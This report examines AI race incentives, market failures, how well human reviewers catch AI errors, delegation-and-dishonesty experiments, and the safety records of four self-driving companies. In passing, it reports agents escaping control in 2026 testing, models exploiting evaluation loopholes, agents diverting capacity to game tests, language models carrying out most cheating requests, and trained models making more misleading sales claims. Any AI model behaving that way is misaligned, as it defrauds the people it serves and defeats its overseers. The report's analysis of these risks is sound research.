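Adding teams makes the race more dangerous whether teams know nothing about capabilities or everything. When they know nothing, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of 1/n, because a larger field leaves each team with a smaller chance of winning and more to gain from skipping precautions. When they know everything, the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead over the runner-up, because otherwise the runner-up could overtake it by abandoning precautions. That lead averages 1/(n + 1), so it shrinks as the field grows.

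The second column also shows why knowledge can be harmful. A team that knows a rival is close behind has to cut its precautions to stay ahead, whereas uninformed teams choose their safety level for an average race. *Racing to the Precipice* likewise concludes that better information about capabilities can increase the danger, and that more teams and more enmity between them can too, particularly when taking risks matters more than skill.

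Enmity between teams greatly increases the risk. If each of two uninformed teams valued a rival's safe victory half as much as its own, both would take full precautions, and the risk would fall from 50% to zero. The exact figures depend on the model's simple assumptions, but they show that a prize leads to a race only if the teams care a great deal about who wins it.

EA Forum's *AI race*, a topic page on a discussion site for effective altruists, says the model fits any technology whose first developer gets a disproportionate share of the benefits and can go faster by relaxing precautions. Most deployers don't need to be first to benefit. A telephone company that adopts an agent a year after its rival can still profit from it and can learn from the rival's accidents. The model also leaves out courts and regulators, so only a team's own wish to avoid a disaster restrains it.

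Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about races to deploy AI than about races to develop it. They would end deployment races sector by sector, by making companies pay for poor safety. The telephone company's costs would then change from those in the first example to those in the second, where the careful firm can charge less. But regulators would have to identify the harm and attribute it to the right company. Being less worried about development races also looks less justified since the 2026 incidents in which agents escaped control during testing.

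They see no straightforward reason for countries to race either, because accidents with deployed AI mostly harm the country that regulates badly. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons, for example, but not nuclear power, where local accidents provoked a backlash against the industry. The analogy works well for a badly supervised hospital system, but less well for an agent that can break into computers abroad. Bengio and colleagues note that AI developed in one country can cause harm in others.

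### Harms that markets leave out

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 experts helped prepare, treats market failure as one of the main obstacles to managing AI risk. Bengio and colleagues write that companies have weaker incentives to invest in safety when harms are spread across many people, delayed or hard to trace. Many of the victims are third parties. For instance, when somebody uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without her consent, she suffers harm that the developer doesn't bear.

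The report also describes a trade-off between speed and safety. A developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor, and a government may hesitate to impose safeguards if it thinks other countries won't. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence about how well these work in the long term. The report says only that careful firms "may" face a disadvantage, and doesn't estimate how large it would be. It summarises research and makes no policy recommendations.

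Kapoor belonged to the report's writing group and Narayanan was one of its senior advisers, though they may not agree with every sentence. But little in the passage on markets contradicts their 2025 essay, which also expects markets to fail where companies can leave others to bear the harm. They and their critics mainly disagree about how often that happens.

Bengio and colleagues identify another risk that no company can manage well alone. A small number of models now support applications in health care, finance, education and other fields, so one fault can spread to all of them. Even models that companies built separately may share weaknesses, because they seem to process information in similar ways. A hospital may supervise its own agent carefully and still suffer when the same model fails at its suppliers.

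### Pinter's model of shared losses

Pinter asks whether market prices could restrain agents whose misbehaviour endangers everyone. In this model, each firm gives an agent a fixed amount of computing capacity, which the agent splits between useful work and an unauthorised task that the firm's owner doesn't value. For example, a coding agent might spend capacity on passing its tests without delivering the software the firm wanted. The owner knows the agent's goals but can't enforce a particular split of the capacity.

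The agent cares about the firm's profit and about its score on the unauthorised task. It chooses the diverted capacity, b, to maximise

m × Π(A − b) + ψ × log(1 + b/b₀)

Here A is the firm's total capacity, Π is the profit it makes with the capacity left for useful work, and m is the share of profit that firms expect to keep after any shared loss. The agent gives weight ψ to its score, and b₀ sets how quickly further diversion becomes less rewarding. After the agent chooses, the owner hires workers to use alongside it.

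Prices discourage diversion. When agents throughout the economy divert more capacity, firms have less useful AI for their employees to work with, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Each remaining unit of useful AI becomes more profitable because it is scarcer and the labour used with it is cheaper, which gives an agent that cares about profit a reason to return to useful work.

This protection is weaker than it may sound. People pay for it through lower output and wages, and it works only if the agent cares about profit. An agent that cared only about its score would divert everything, whatever happened to wages.

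Shared losses weaken the protection further. As agents divert more capacity in total, a common event that destroys part of every firm's output becomes more likely. Pinter sets the probability of this event at 1 − e^(−ξX), where X is total diversion, ξ is the sensitivity of the risk to diversion, and e is now the mathematical constant of about 2.718. A loss reduces profits but leaves the agents' scores intact. An agent that expects a loss therefore has less incentive to do useful work and diverts more, which makes a loss even more likely.

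As a result, the same economy can settle into a good or a bad state. In one illustration, agents divert about 3% of capacity in the good state and 87% in the bad one, and each state persists because agents expect it to. A third solution, at about 35%, is unstable. Under the formula, the chance of a shared loss is roughly 14% in the good state and 99% in the bad one. Pinter chose the numbers, including a loss that destroys 99% of output, to show that two stable states are possible, so they can't be used to estimate how likely the bad state is.

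Owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for work it hasn't done. More verification reduces diversion but doesn't always make people better off. When every firm verifies more, useful production grows and wages rise, so each owner gains less than expected. If firms didn't share losses, they would therefore buy slightly too much verification. But when they do, each firm's verification also protects the others, so firms may buy too much or too little, depending on which effect is larger.

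Pinter gets a clearer result when firms move a little money from AI capacity to verification. If they all do this together, starting from the amounts they would choose for themselves, the shift lowers both diversion and the risk of a shared loss without reducing useful output. In this model, a rule that only requires more checking may achieve less than expected, while one that leads firms to run somewhat less AI and check it better improves welfare. But cutting AI in every industry isn't always right. In an example with two industries, expanding AI in the one whose agents divert very little raises the value of useful work in the other, and total diversion falls.

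Pinter prompted four language models for plausible values, three times each. Their central answers imply only one stable state, in which agents divert between 1% and 7% of capacity and the annual chance of a shared loss is 0.1% to 1.3%. Fear of shared losses adds almost nothing to diversion in these cases. The language models also supplied 36 scenarios, two of which produced loss probabilities of about 68% and 83%. None of these figures comes from observing real agents, and the low rate of diversion largely reflects assumptions in the language models' answers. Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, but the paper gives the author's own views.

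Narayanan and Kapoor would probably object that a company will notice an agent that games its tests before trusting it with anything important. They describe deception by AI as an engineering problem and point out that developers have an advantage because they can examine a system's internals. Bengio and colleagues have since reported that models now more commonly tell tests apart from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, and that methods for explaining a model's internal workings are still unreliable. A good record on small tasks is therefore weaker evidence about large ones than Narayanan and Kapoor assumed in 2025.

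### Whether AI will outstrip people who use it

All of Narayanan and Kapoor's replies assume that AI won't be meaningfully more capable than people who work with it. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, rejects this assumption. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin to improve itself in a loop within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will invalidate any calculation based on AI's supposed limits. Narayanan accepts that his framework wouldn't hold if this happened, but he and Kapoor expect AI's role in AI research to grow gradually, without a single moment when self-improvement begins.

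The assumption matters because human review is useful only if the reviewer can recognise a mistake. The two authors acknowledge that in chess, a person working with a computer can hardly do better than accept its moves. If account changes were like chess, the telephone company's clerk would catch almost no errors and might overrule some correct decisions. The company would then have no reason to employ her, even if it paid for all the harm. Limits on what the agent can access would still help, because they don't require anyone to outthink it.

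Narayanan and Kapoor expect few real tasks to resemble chess, where AI far outperforms people, and they made two predictions that could be used to test this view. One is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They reason that such events contain a lot of unavoidable uncertainty and that good human forecasters are already close to the limit of accuracy. A fair test would give AI systems and trained teams the same questions before the events and compare their scores afterwards. Beating untrained people or scoring highly on a general reasoning test wouldn't count. A narrow AI victory would be hard to interpret, because they didn't specify how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as poorly calibrated probabilities.

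They also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. An AI system that won more arguments than a trained debater wouldn't refute this prediction, because people give up little or nothing by saying they believe a claim.

If an AI raised more money for charity than a trained fundraiser, that might not refute the claim either, because people often give willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor raised this objection to an experiment in which participants could give up a £20 bonus to charity. A decisive test would have to measure whether AI can persuade people to do something that clearly harms them.

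However, the prediction may be too narrow when applied to human control. A clerk who approves a bad account change because an AI agent explained it persuasively isn't acting against her own interests, since the loss falls on her employer or the customer and approving it probably saves her time.

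## Experiments on delegating to machines and on supervising them

The economic models so far assume that companies keep control of AI only when it is profitable. If managers also value control for its own sake, they may keep more of it than the models predict. But human review gives little protection if the reviewer misses most errors. Experiments have measured both how much people want control and how well they use it.

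### The wish to stay in control

People will pay to decide for themselves. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let participants bet either on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly, and separately asked how likely each was to succeed. Based on those estimates, participants would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of decisions if they had cared only about money. They did so in 64.9%, and the average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to stay in control.

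This result supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument only if managers feel the same way about AI agents. The partner in the quiz was a person, and participants paid for control out of their own earnings. A manager who keeps an unprofitable clerk spends the owners' money, so control costs her less, but only until the owners or a cheaper rival force her to stop.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested how much control people want over a machine. In the first study, 288 people predicted how 20 high-school students had ranked on a maths test, and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They could use a statistical model that missed by 17.5 percentile points on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points. Those who could adjust the model also made more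 accurate predictions, because more of them used it.

The second study, with 816 people online, varied how much participants could adjust the model's forecasts. When they couldn't change the forecasts, 47% chose to use the model. That rose to 71% when they could change them by up to 10 points, and 68% when they could change them by up to 2. Participants wanted some control but hardly cared how much. A software company could therefore satisfy nervous customers with a setting or an "approve" button that barely affects what its agent does.

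People do not always resist handing over control. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's. In an earlier experiment that Dietvorst and colleagues describe, most participants chose the algorithm until they saw it make mistakes. An AI agent that rarely errs gives its users few occasions to become wary, even if those errors are very damaging.

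Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) found a stronger wish to keep doing the work. In two studies in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, participants did a short task themselves and also delegated it to people and to machines. Afterwards, 74% said they would rather do it themselves in future. But delegating saved them only a few minutes, whereas a company may save an employee's salary.

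### How many errors reviewers catch

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. It can lead people to follow bad advice, or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Much of the evidence on how it affects professionals comes from radiology, where researchers can compare each decision with a known diagnosis.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans on a standard scale. Each scan came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

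| Radiologists' experience | Scans classified correctly when the suggestion was right | Scans classified correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These results make the 80% catch rate assumed for the telephone company's clerk look optimistic. At that rate, her review cost $4 and was worth $8. If she did as well as the very experienced radiologists given wrong advice, the review would be worth about $4.55. If she did only as well as the inexperienced ones, it would be worth about $2, and even a company that paid for all its errors would do better without the review.

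The exact rates may not apply outside the experiment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the radiologists were responding to simulated advice, not a working product. They also read every scan with a suggestion attached, so the experiment can't show how well they would have read the scans without one.

A 2026 study at the University of Nottingham made that comparison with a commercial AI tool. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, reports that the 10 readers worked in Britain's breast screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. They read the scans alone and then, six weeks later, with the tool. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the 60 test cases included 14 in which the AI missed a cancer. The median reader found 71% of those cancers when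 working alone and 39% with the AI. Eye tracking showed that readers also looked at these scans slightly less intently with the AI.

In the 14 cases where the AI wrongly flagged something, by contrast, readers correctly cleared 39% of patients, up from 21% when they worked alone. People seem to dismiss a bad suggestion more easily than they notice a missing one. But the readers always used the AI in the second round, and they raised fewer concerns in both kinds of case, so part of the change may reflect a general reluctance to flag anything. The sample was also small.

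If the pattern holds elsewhere, a clerk will be better at questioning an unnecessary account change than at noticing that an agent failed to report suspected fraud. An approval screen is particularly poor protection against omissions because it shows the clerk only what the agent proposes to do.

Experience protects some reviewers from being misled by an AI's false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each figure is based on only 30 readings. A company that relies on such experts has to keep training them.

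People may also be more suspicious of a machine than of a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared radiologists' second opinions when the first came from an AI system and when it came from another person. The odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after a wrong AI opinion as after a wrong human one. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI, at 80.8% compared with 85.0%, because at the chosen setting it raised more false alarms, and the radiologists did not correct enough of them to make up the difference.

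Managers could easily overlook weak supervision, because AI advice may still improve results on average. In an experiment covered by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), 12 radiologists read 150 breast scans and found 81.7% of cancers alone and 87.2% with AI, which the researchers described as comparable. A hospital that tracked only the overall detection rate would have no reason for concern, even if its radiologists were catching few of the AI's mistakes. To measure supervision, it would have to look separately at the cases the AI got wrong.

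People also stay closer to a model's forecast when they see it before making their own. In the experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who saw the forecast first and could change it freely ended up 8 points away from it on average, compared with 19 points for those who forecast without seeing it. Staying close improved their accuracy because the model was better than they were, but the same habit is harmful when the machine is wrong.

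One remedy is to have the person and the machine judge separately and send disagreements to someone else. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* cites a trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI replaced the second of two radiologists. The programme found about as many cancers with half as many human readings, though 38% more cases went to arbitration. Breast screening could save money this way because it already paid two people to read each scan, whereas the telephone company would have to start paying its clerk to work out each account change from scratch.

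Checking an AI agent's work may be harder than checking an AI's reading of a scan. A radiologist can examine the same image as the AI, but a clerk may see only the agent's description of what it did, and a software reviewer may face hundreds of lines of unfamiliar code. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to a machine when its output is harder to verify. Explanations don't reliably help, and can make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

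### Vague instructions and dishonest results

In the experiments described so far, the reviewers wanted the right answer. But a company may profit from an agent's misconduct, and its managers then have a reason not to look too closely.

Köbis and colleagues used a die-rolling game to test whether people are less honest when they delegate to a machine. Participants saw ten rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers, so they could profit by lying. In the first study, which had 597 participants, some reported the rolls themselves and others delegated the reports to a simple program. About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. Honesty fell to about 75% when people told the program exactly what to report for each roll, and to about half when they trained it by choosing a set of example reports. When they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only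 about 15% chose complete accuracy. A second study, in which delegation was voluntary, produced similar results.

The 15% figure is close to the roughly 14% expected if people had turned the dial at random, since only one of its seven settings counted as honest. But the main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers reported, so the fall in honesty wasn't just due to how they classified the settings. They think vague instructions make cheating easier because people can get a dishonest result without asking for one.

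This adds to the danger in Hendrycks's scenario, where companies give their agents broader goals as they come to trust them. A manager who tells an agent to increase sales may never have to decide whether it should mislead customers. She can also say afterwards that she didn't know it would, although the Air Canada case suggests a court may hold the company responsible anyway.

In later studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for human agents and for language models. In the die game, they were about equally likely to ask a person or a machine to cheat. In a task about reporting taxable income, they were only slightly more likely to ask a machine. Across the two tasks, however, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 95% of such requests in the die game and 60%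 in the tax task.

An employee's refusal to carry out an improper order is a form of human control, though few companies would count it as one. A company that replaces the employee with an AI agent loses that check, even if it keeps every formal review. It may not see this as a loss, because the refusal protected customers or the tax authority rather than its profits.

Developers can restore some of this protection. Köbis and colleagues had the most success when they added an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of each user's instructions. General reminders about honesty worked much less well on three of the four models, so developers would have to anticipate each kind of cheating. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may respond differently.

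Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more cooperation when people delegated their choices in a game about avoiding a shared loss. Köbis and colleagues studied tasks with small sums and no social interaction, so their results are better evidence of the effect of vague instructions than of how common fraud would be in a business.

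### Models trained to win customers

Competition can also produce misconduct that nobody requested. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. The training worked as follows:

1. A model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story.
2. Another language model played 20 members of the public, who commented on the messages and chose between them.
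3. El and Zou trained the model to write more like the winner and, in one version of the method, to predict the comments as well.

They then compared the trained models with the originals on new material. GPT-4o, another language model, checked the messages for misleading claims. The table gives the results for the version that learned from comments.

| Task and model | Share of contests won against the original | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
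|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading claims became more common in five of the six cases, although the prompts included instructions to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material.

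Some of the increases are too small to be convincing. GPT-4o checked each set of messages three times, and in two of those checks it found the same rate of misrepresentation, 2.54%, in Llama's sales pitches before and after training. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with a differently designed audience, misrepresentation in sales rose again, but election disinformation didn't change on average. The clearest result is that disinformation in Qwen's social media posts nearly tripled, though it rose less with the second audience.

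Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions, choosing them in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. But they never received a product, so they couldn't return it or warn other buyers, and the company's share of the harm, s, was effectively zero throughout. The experiment is a good test of what happens when sellers face no consequences, but it can't show whether refunds, reputation and the American ban on deceptive selling would be enough to stop sellers from deceiving buyers.

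A sales manager would see more sales but would struggle to spot a rise in false claims from 2.3% to 2.6% in a small sample, so a company would have to look for this problem to find it. El and Zou ran into one precaution by a developer when OpenAI's system refused to let them train one of its models on election material. They found no comparable restriction for sales or social media.

### From individuals to companies

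Participants in these experiments mostly decided alone, with small sums at stake. In a company, a sales manager may want an agent to act immediately, while a lawyer wants signed approval for every action and the finance department refuses to pay for more reviewers. A laboratory study of individuals can't show who wins that argument, or how the answer changes when a rival cuts its prices or a regulator opens an investigation.

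Companies can also supervise their reviewers in ways these experiments didn't test. A bank could slip known errors into a clerk's queue and retrain her if she missed them. But she might review hundreds of actions a day for years, whereas the Nottingham readers examined a few dozen scans and knew that cameras were tracking their eyes.

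## Four self-driving companies compared

An industry's history may show whether careful companies outlast careless ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's main modern example is self-driving cars, and their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute compares four companies. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, expanded cautiously, published safety information voluntarily and became the leader. Cruise, owned by General Motors, expanded more aggressively, had a worse safety record and was about to close. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. Critics accuse Tesla of testing unfinished software on its customers. The company faced lawsuits and investigations, and the essay left open how much these would cost it.

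Narayanan and Kapoor say that market success in the self-driving industry has correlated with safety, and they "think that these correlations are causal." They give regulation a "small but helpful" part. Both judgements depend on what ended Uber's and Cruise's self-driving businesses, and on what has happened to Tesla since.

### Uber's test car in Arizona

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was travelling at 45 mph and was more than 100 metres away. The software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian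 or predicted her path.

Uber had designed the software not to brake hard once a collision was imminent, and relied on the operator in the driver's seat to step in. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed three of Uber's failings as contributing causes: poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators, and too little protection against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Cameras filmed the operators, but Uber rarely checked the footage. The NTSB also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing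 and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

Uber had recently weakened human control of its test cars. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one less than five months before the crash, and that its self-driving unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. Better software was evidently achievable, since Uber later told the NTSB that its revised system would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that companies learn from costly errors, although the estimate is Uber's own and the company learned after a death.

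Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its test programme in the state, Fortune (2019) reported. Polk (2019), the county attorney who reviewed the case, wrote in a letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She gave no reasons, but returned the case to another prosecutor's office and recommended an expert analysis of what the operator could have seen. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, so the criminal blame fell on the operator, who was in the moral crumple zone.

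Arizona had suspended Uber's testing, but investors were still willing to fund its self-driving unit. Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, and in April 2019 Toyota, its supplier Denso and a SoftBank fund agreed to invest $1 billion in the unit, at a valuation of $7.25 billion. Uber gave up the unit only in December 2020, almost three years after Herzberg's death, when it transferred the business to Aurora, another self-driving company, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. By then the pandemic had sharply reduced demand for Uber's rides, and the company had dismissed about a quarter of its staff.

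### Cruise's permits in California

Safety played a more direct part in Cruise's failure. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi with nobody on board. The robotaxi braked but hit her too. It then tried to pull over, as it was programmed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

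Cruise's staff knew about the dragging when they began briefing regulators the next morning, but they didn't mention it. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that they had meant to show officials a video of the whole event and let them draw their own conclusions, but that a poor internet connection disrupted the video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen only the footage up to the first stop and had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed this. Its first written reports to the federal government also left out the dragging.

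The consequences came quickly:

- On 24 October 2023, the department suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver, because it considered the cars unsafe and because it said Cruise had misrepresented their safety.
- Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country, including in states that had not ordered it to.
- In November, it recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software, and its chief executive resigned.
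- In December, it dismissed about a quarter of its staff.

Cruise's penalties were small. It agreed to pay $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. It also agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. The total of about $2.1 million is roughly 0.02% of the more than $10 billion that GM spent on Cruise.

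The lost time hurt Cruise far more. While Cruise was rebuilding its service with human drivers, Waymo went from 50,000 to 100,000 paid rides a week in a few months of 2024, according to Lazzaro (2024), in *AI makes self-driving cars possible*. GM put another $850 million into Cruise in June 2024 but stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. It didn't cite the collision, but Cruise would have been in a much better position to compete if it had not spent the previous year off the road.

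### The federal crash-reporting order

Cruise's $1.5 million penalty was for breaking the crash-reporting rule that makes much of this comparison possible. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes in which an automated system was operating at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. They must report serious crashes within days. NHTSA publishes the data. It can also act to take vehicles off the road if it finds a safety defect (CBS News, *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*, 2026).

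The order sets different reporting rules for two kinds of system. With driver assistance, known as Level 2, a person must supervise the car constantly, and the company has to report only the more serious crashes. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions, and its maker has to report many minor collisions too. When Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, it put the human monitor in the passenger seat, which brought the service under the stricter rules, according to ArenaEV.

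Gaps in these reports make it harder to compare companies. The order doesn't require companies to report how many miles they have driven, so outsiders usually have to estimate crash rates. A company can also ask NHTSA to keep its description of a crash confidential. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) reported that Tesla was the only operator of self-driving vehicles to withhold all of these descriptions, whereas Waymo and others published detailed accounts.

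The order also applies only after a crash. The NTSB recommended after the Tempe crash that companies submit a safety assessment before testing on public roads. NHTSA (2020) acknowledged the recommendation in a letter, but the 2021 order required crash reports instead.

### Tesla's monitors and its crashes

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that transport accidents are usually easy to trace to a faulty product. Tesla's first year in Austin shows how much this depends on disclosure. By early 2026, the company had reported 14 crashes there, two with minor injuries, but the public could not read its account of any of them. TechSpot points out that these cars carried a trained monitor ready to intervene.

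EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) calculated a crash rate by dividing an estimated 800,000 miles by the 14 crashes. Human drivers in the United States have a police-recorded crash about every 500,000 miles, which would make Tesla's rate nearly nine times as high. Including minor crashes that nobody reports brings the human figure closer to one every 200,000 miles, and Tesla's rate is then about 3.5 times as high. Even this comparison may be unfair to Tesla, because few human drivers would report to anyone that they had touched a pole at walking pace. The figures suggest that the supervised cars had many small collisions, but can't show whether the cars were more dangerous than human drivers.

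Tesla's descriptions of its robotaxi crashes became public in May 2026. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a remote employee was driving in at least two of them. In July 2025, after a monitor asked for help, the remote driver sped up, mounted a curb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026, another remote driver hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. At other companies, remote staff usually advise the software rather than drive the car.

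These two crashes are a reason to doubt that more human control always means more safety. A person who steers a car through a video link may drive worse than the software, or may receive only the situations that the software couldn't handle. The reports don't show which. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, writes that every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision, but this is inevitable because takeovers that went well don't produce crash reports.

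Tesla began removing the monitors from some Austin cars in January 2026. The review rule for a single company would predict this, since a robotaxi with an employee on board saves no wages. Tesla replaced the monitors with cheaper forms of control. It kept the cars mostly on slow roads in limited areas, ran them only at certain hours and had staff who could take over remotely.

The company then published increasingly large numbers of miles driven without a monitor:

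| Date of the claim | Miles | What Tesla said about safety |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 380,000 | No "notable" incidents |
| September 2026 | 1 million | |
| October 2026 | 3.1 million | Nobody injured by a robotaxi |

The July figure comes from an earnings call covered in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026), and the September figure from *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026). The October figure is in a safety report that Tesla published with an explanation of its methods. According to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026), the injury count includes only collisions in which the robotaxi made the first contact. It therefore excludes a crash in which one vehicle knocked another into a stationary robotaxi, sending someone in the second vehicle to hospital.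 That exclusion seems fair. The count does include crashes in which a remote employee was helping or driving.

Tesla estimates that human drivers would have caused 9.1 crashes with injuries over the same distance. If that is right and crashes happen independently, drivers as safe as the average human would have avoided all such crashes only about once in 9,000 attempts. This would be strong evidence that the cars cause fewer injuries than people do. But Tesla estimates that human drivers would have hit only 0.52 pedestrians and cyclists, so average drivers would have hit none about 60% of the time. By the rule of thumb for rare errors, Tesla would need about 18 million miles without hitting a pedestrian or cyclist to show that its cars are better than people at avoiding them.

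Even the stronger result depends on whether Tesla's human drivers faced the same conditions. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the car news site Electrek, says that the driverless cars avoid highways and mostly travel slowly. In the 43 crash reports then available, the median speed before a crash was 1 mph and the highest was 29 mph. Human drivers would also seldom injure anyone at those speeds. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) reports that NHTSA is examining reports that the cars broke speed limits near schools, though none of these incidents led to a collision.

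On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial rides in the Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger couldn't take over even in an emergency. Tesla itself certified that the car met federal safety standards, as American carmakers normally do. NHTSA opened an audit of that certification the same day. Its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the agency will examine how far Tesla relied on treating some standards as inapplicable to such a car.

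By mid-November, the federal data contained eight Cybercab crashes. Four were minor and involved cars with no driver. One car drove into a deep pothole, one went over a sidewalk and a curb at up to 3 mph, and other vehicles ran into the remaining two. The other four crashes happened during tests with a human driver, in Cybercabs fitted with a steering wheel and pedals. One was a collision at 53 mph, and one person in the four crashes went to hospital. Tesla has again withheld its descriptions of these tests, so outsiders can't tell who was at fault in these crashes, which include the most serious of the eight.

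Tesla's older driver-assistance system has cost it more. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found the company one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot killed a young woman, Naibel Benavides Leon, and badly injured her boyfriend. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, and the company said it would appeal. Tesla can afford one such verdict, which is about 3% of its 2024 profit, but a long series would give it a strong reason to monitor drivers more closely.

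### Did safety decide who succeeded?

Four companies are too few to establish a cause. If safety had no effect on success, the most careful of four companies would still come first one time in four. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote about the companies' attitudes after two of the companies had failed, and it is easy to see a careless culture in a company that has had a notorious accident. In 2019, Fortune cited Cruise as more careful than Uber because Cruise put two people in its test cars when Uber used one.

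The choice of companies also affects the comparison, which leaves out Argo AI, a company backed by Ford and Volkswagen. Argo closed in October 2022 when its owners stopped funding it, though it had had no accident comparable to those at Uber and Cruise. Its failure suggests that a company can be careful enough to avoid a scandal and still run out of time or money.

Money might also explain Waymo's lead. Alphabet could afford years of slow testing before it expected any income, so its wealth may have made both the caution and the success possible. This can't be the whole explanation, because GM also spent billions on Cruise, and Uber's unit found rich investors. Better technology is harder to rule out. A car that recognises pedestrians more reliably has fewer accidents and can also serve more streets, whatever its maker's attitude to safety. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this, since they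 claim that unreliable AI doesn't sell. But Waymo's lead would then be a reward for good engineering, and would tell us less about whether the market rewards a company for keeping people in control.

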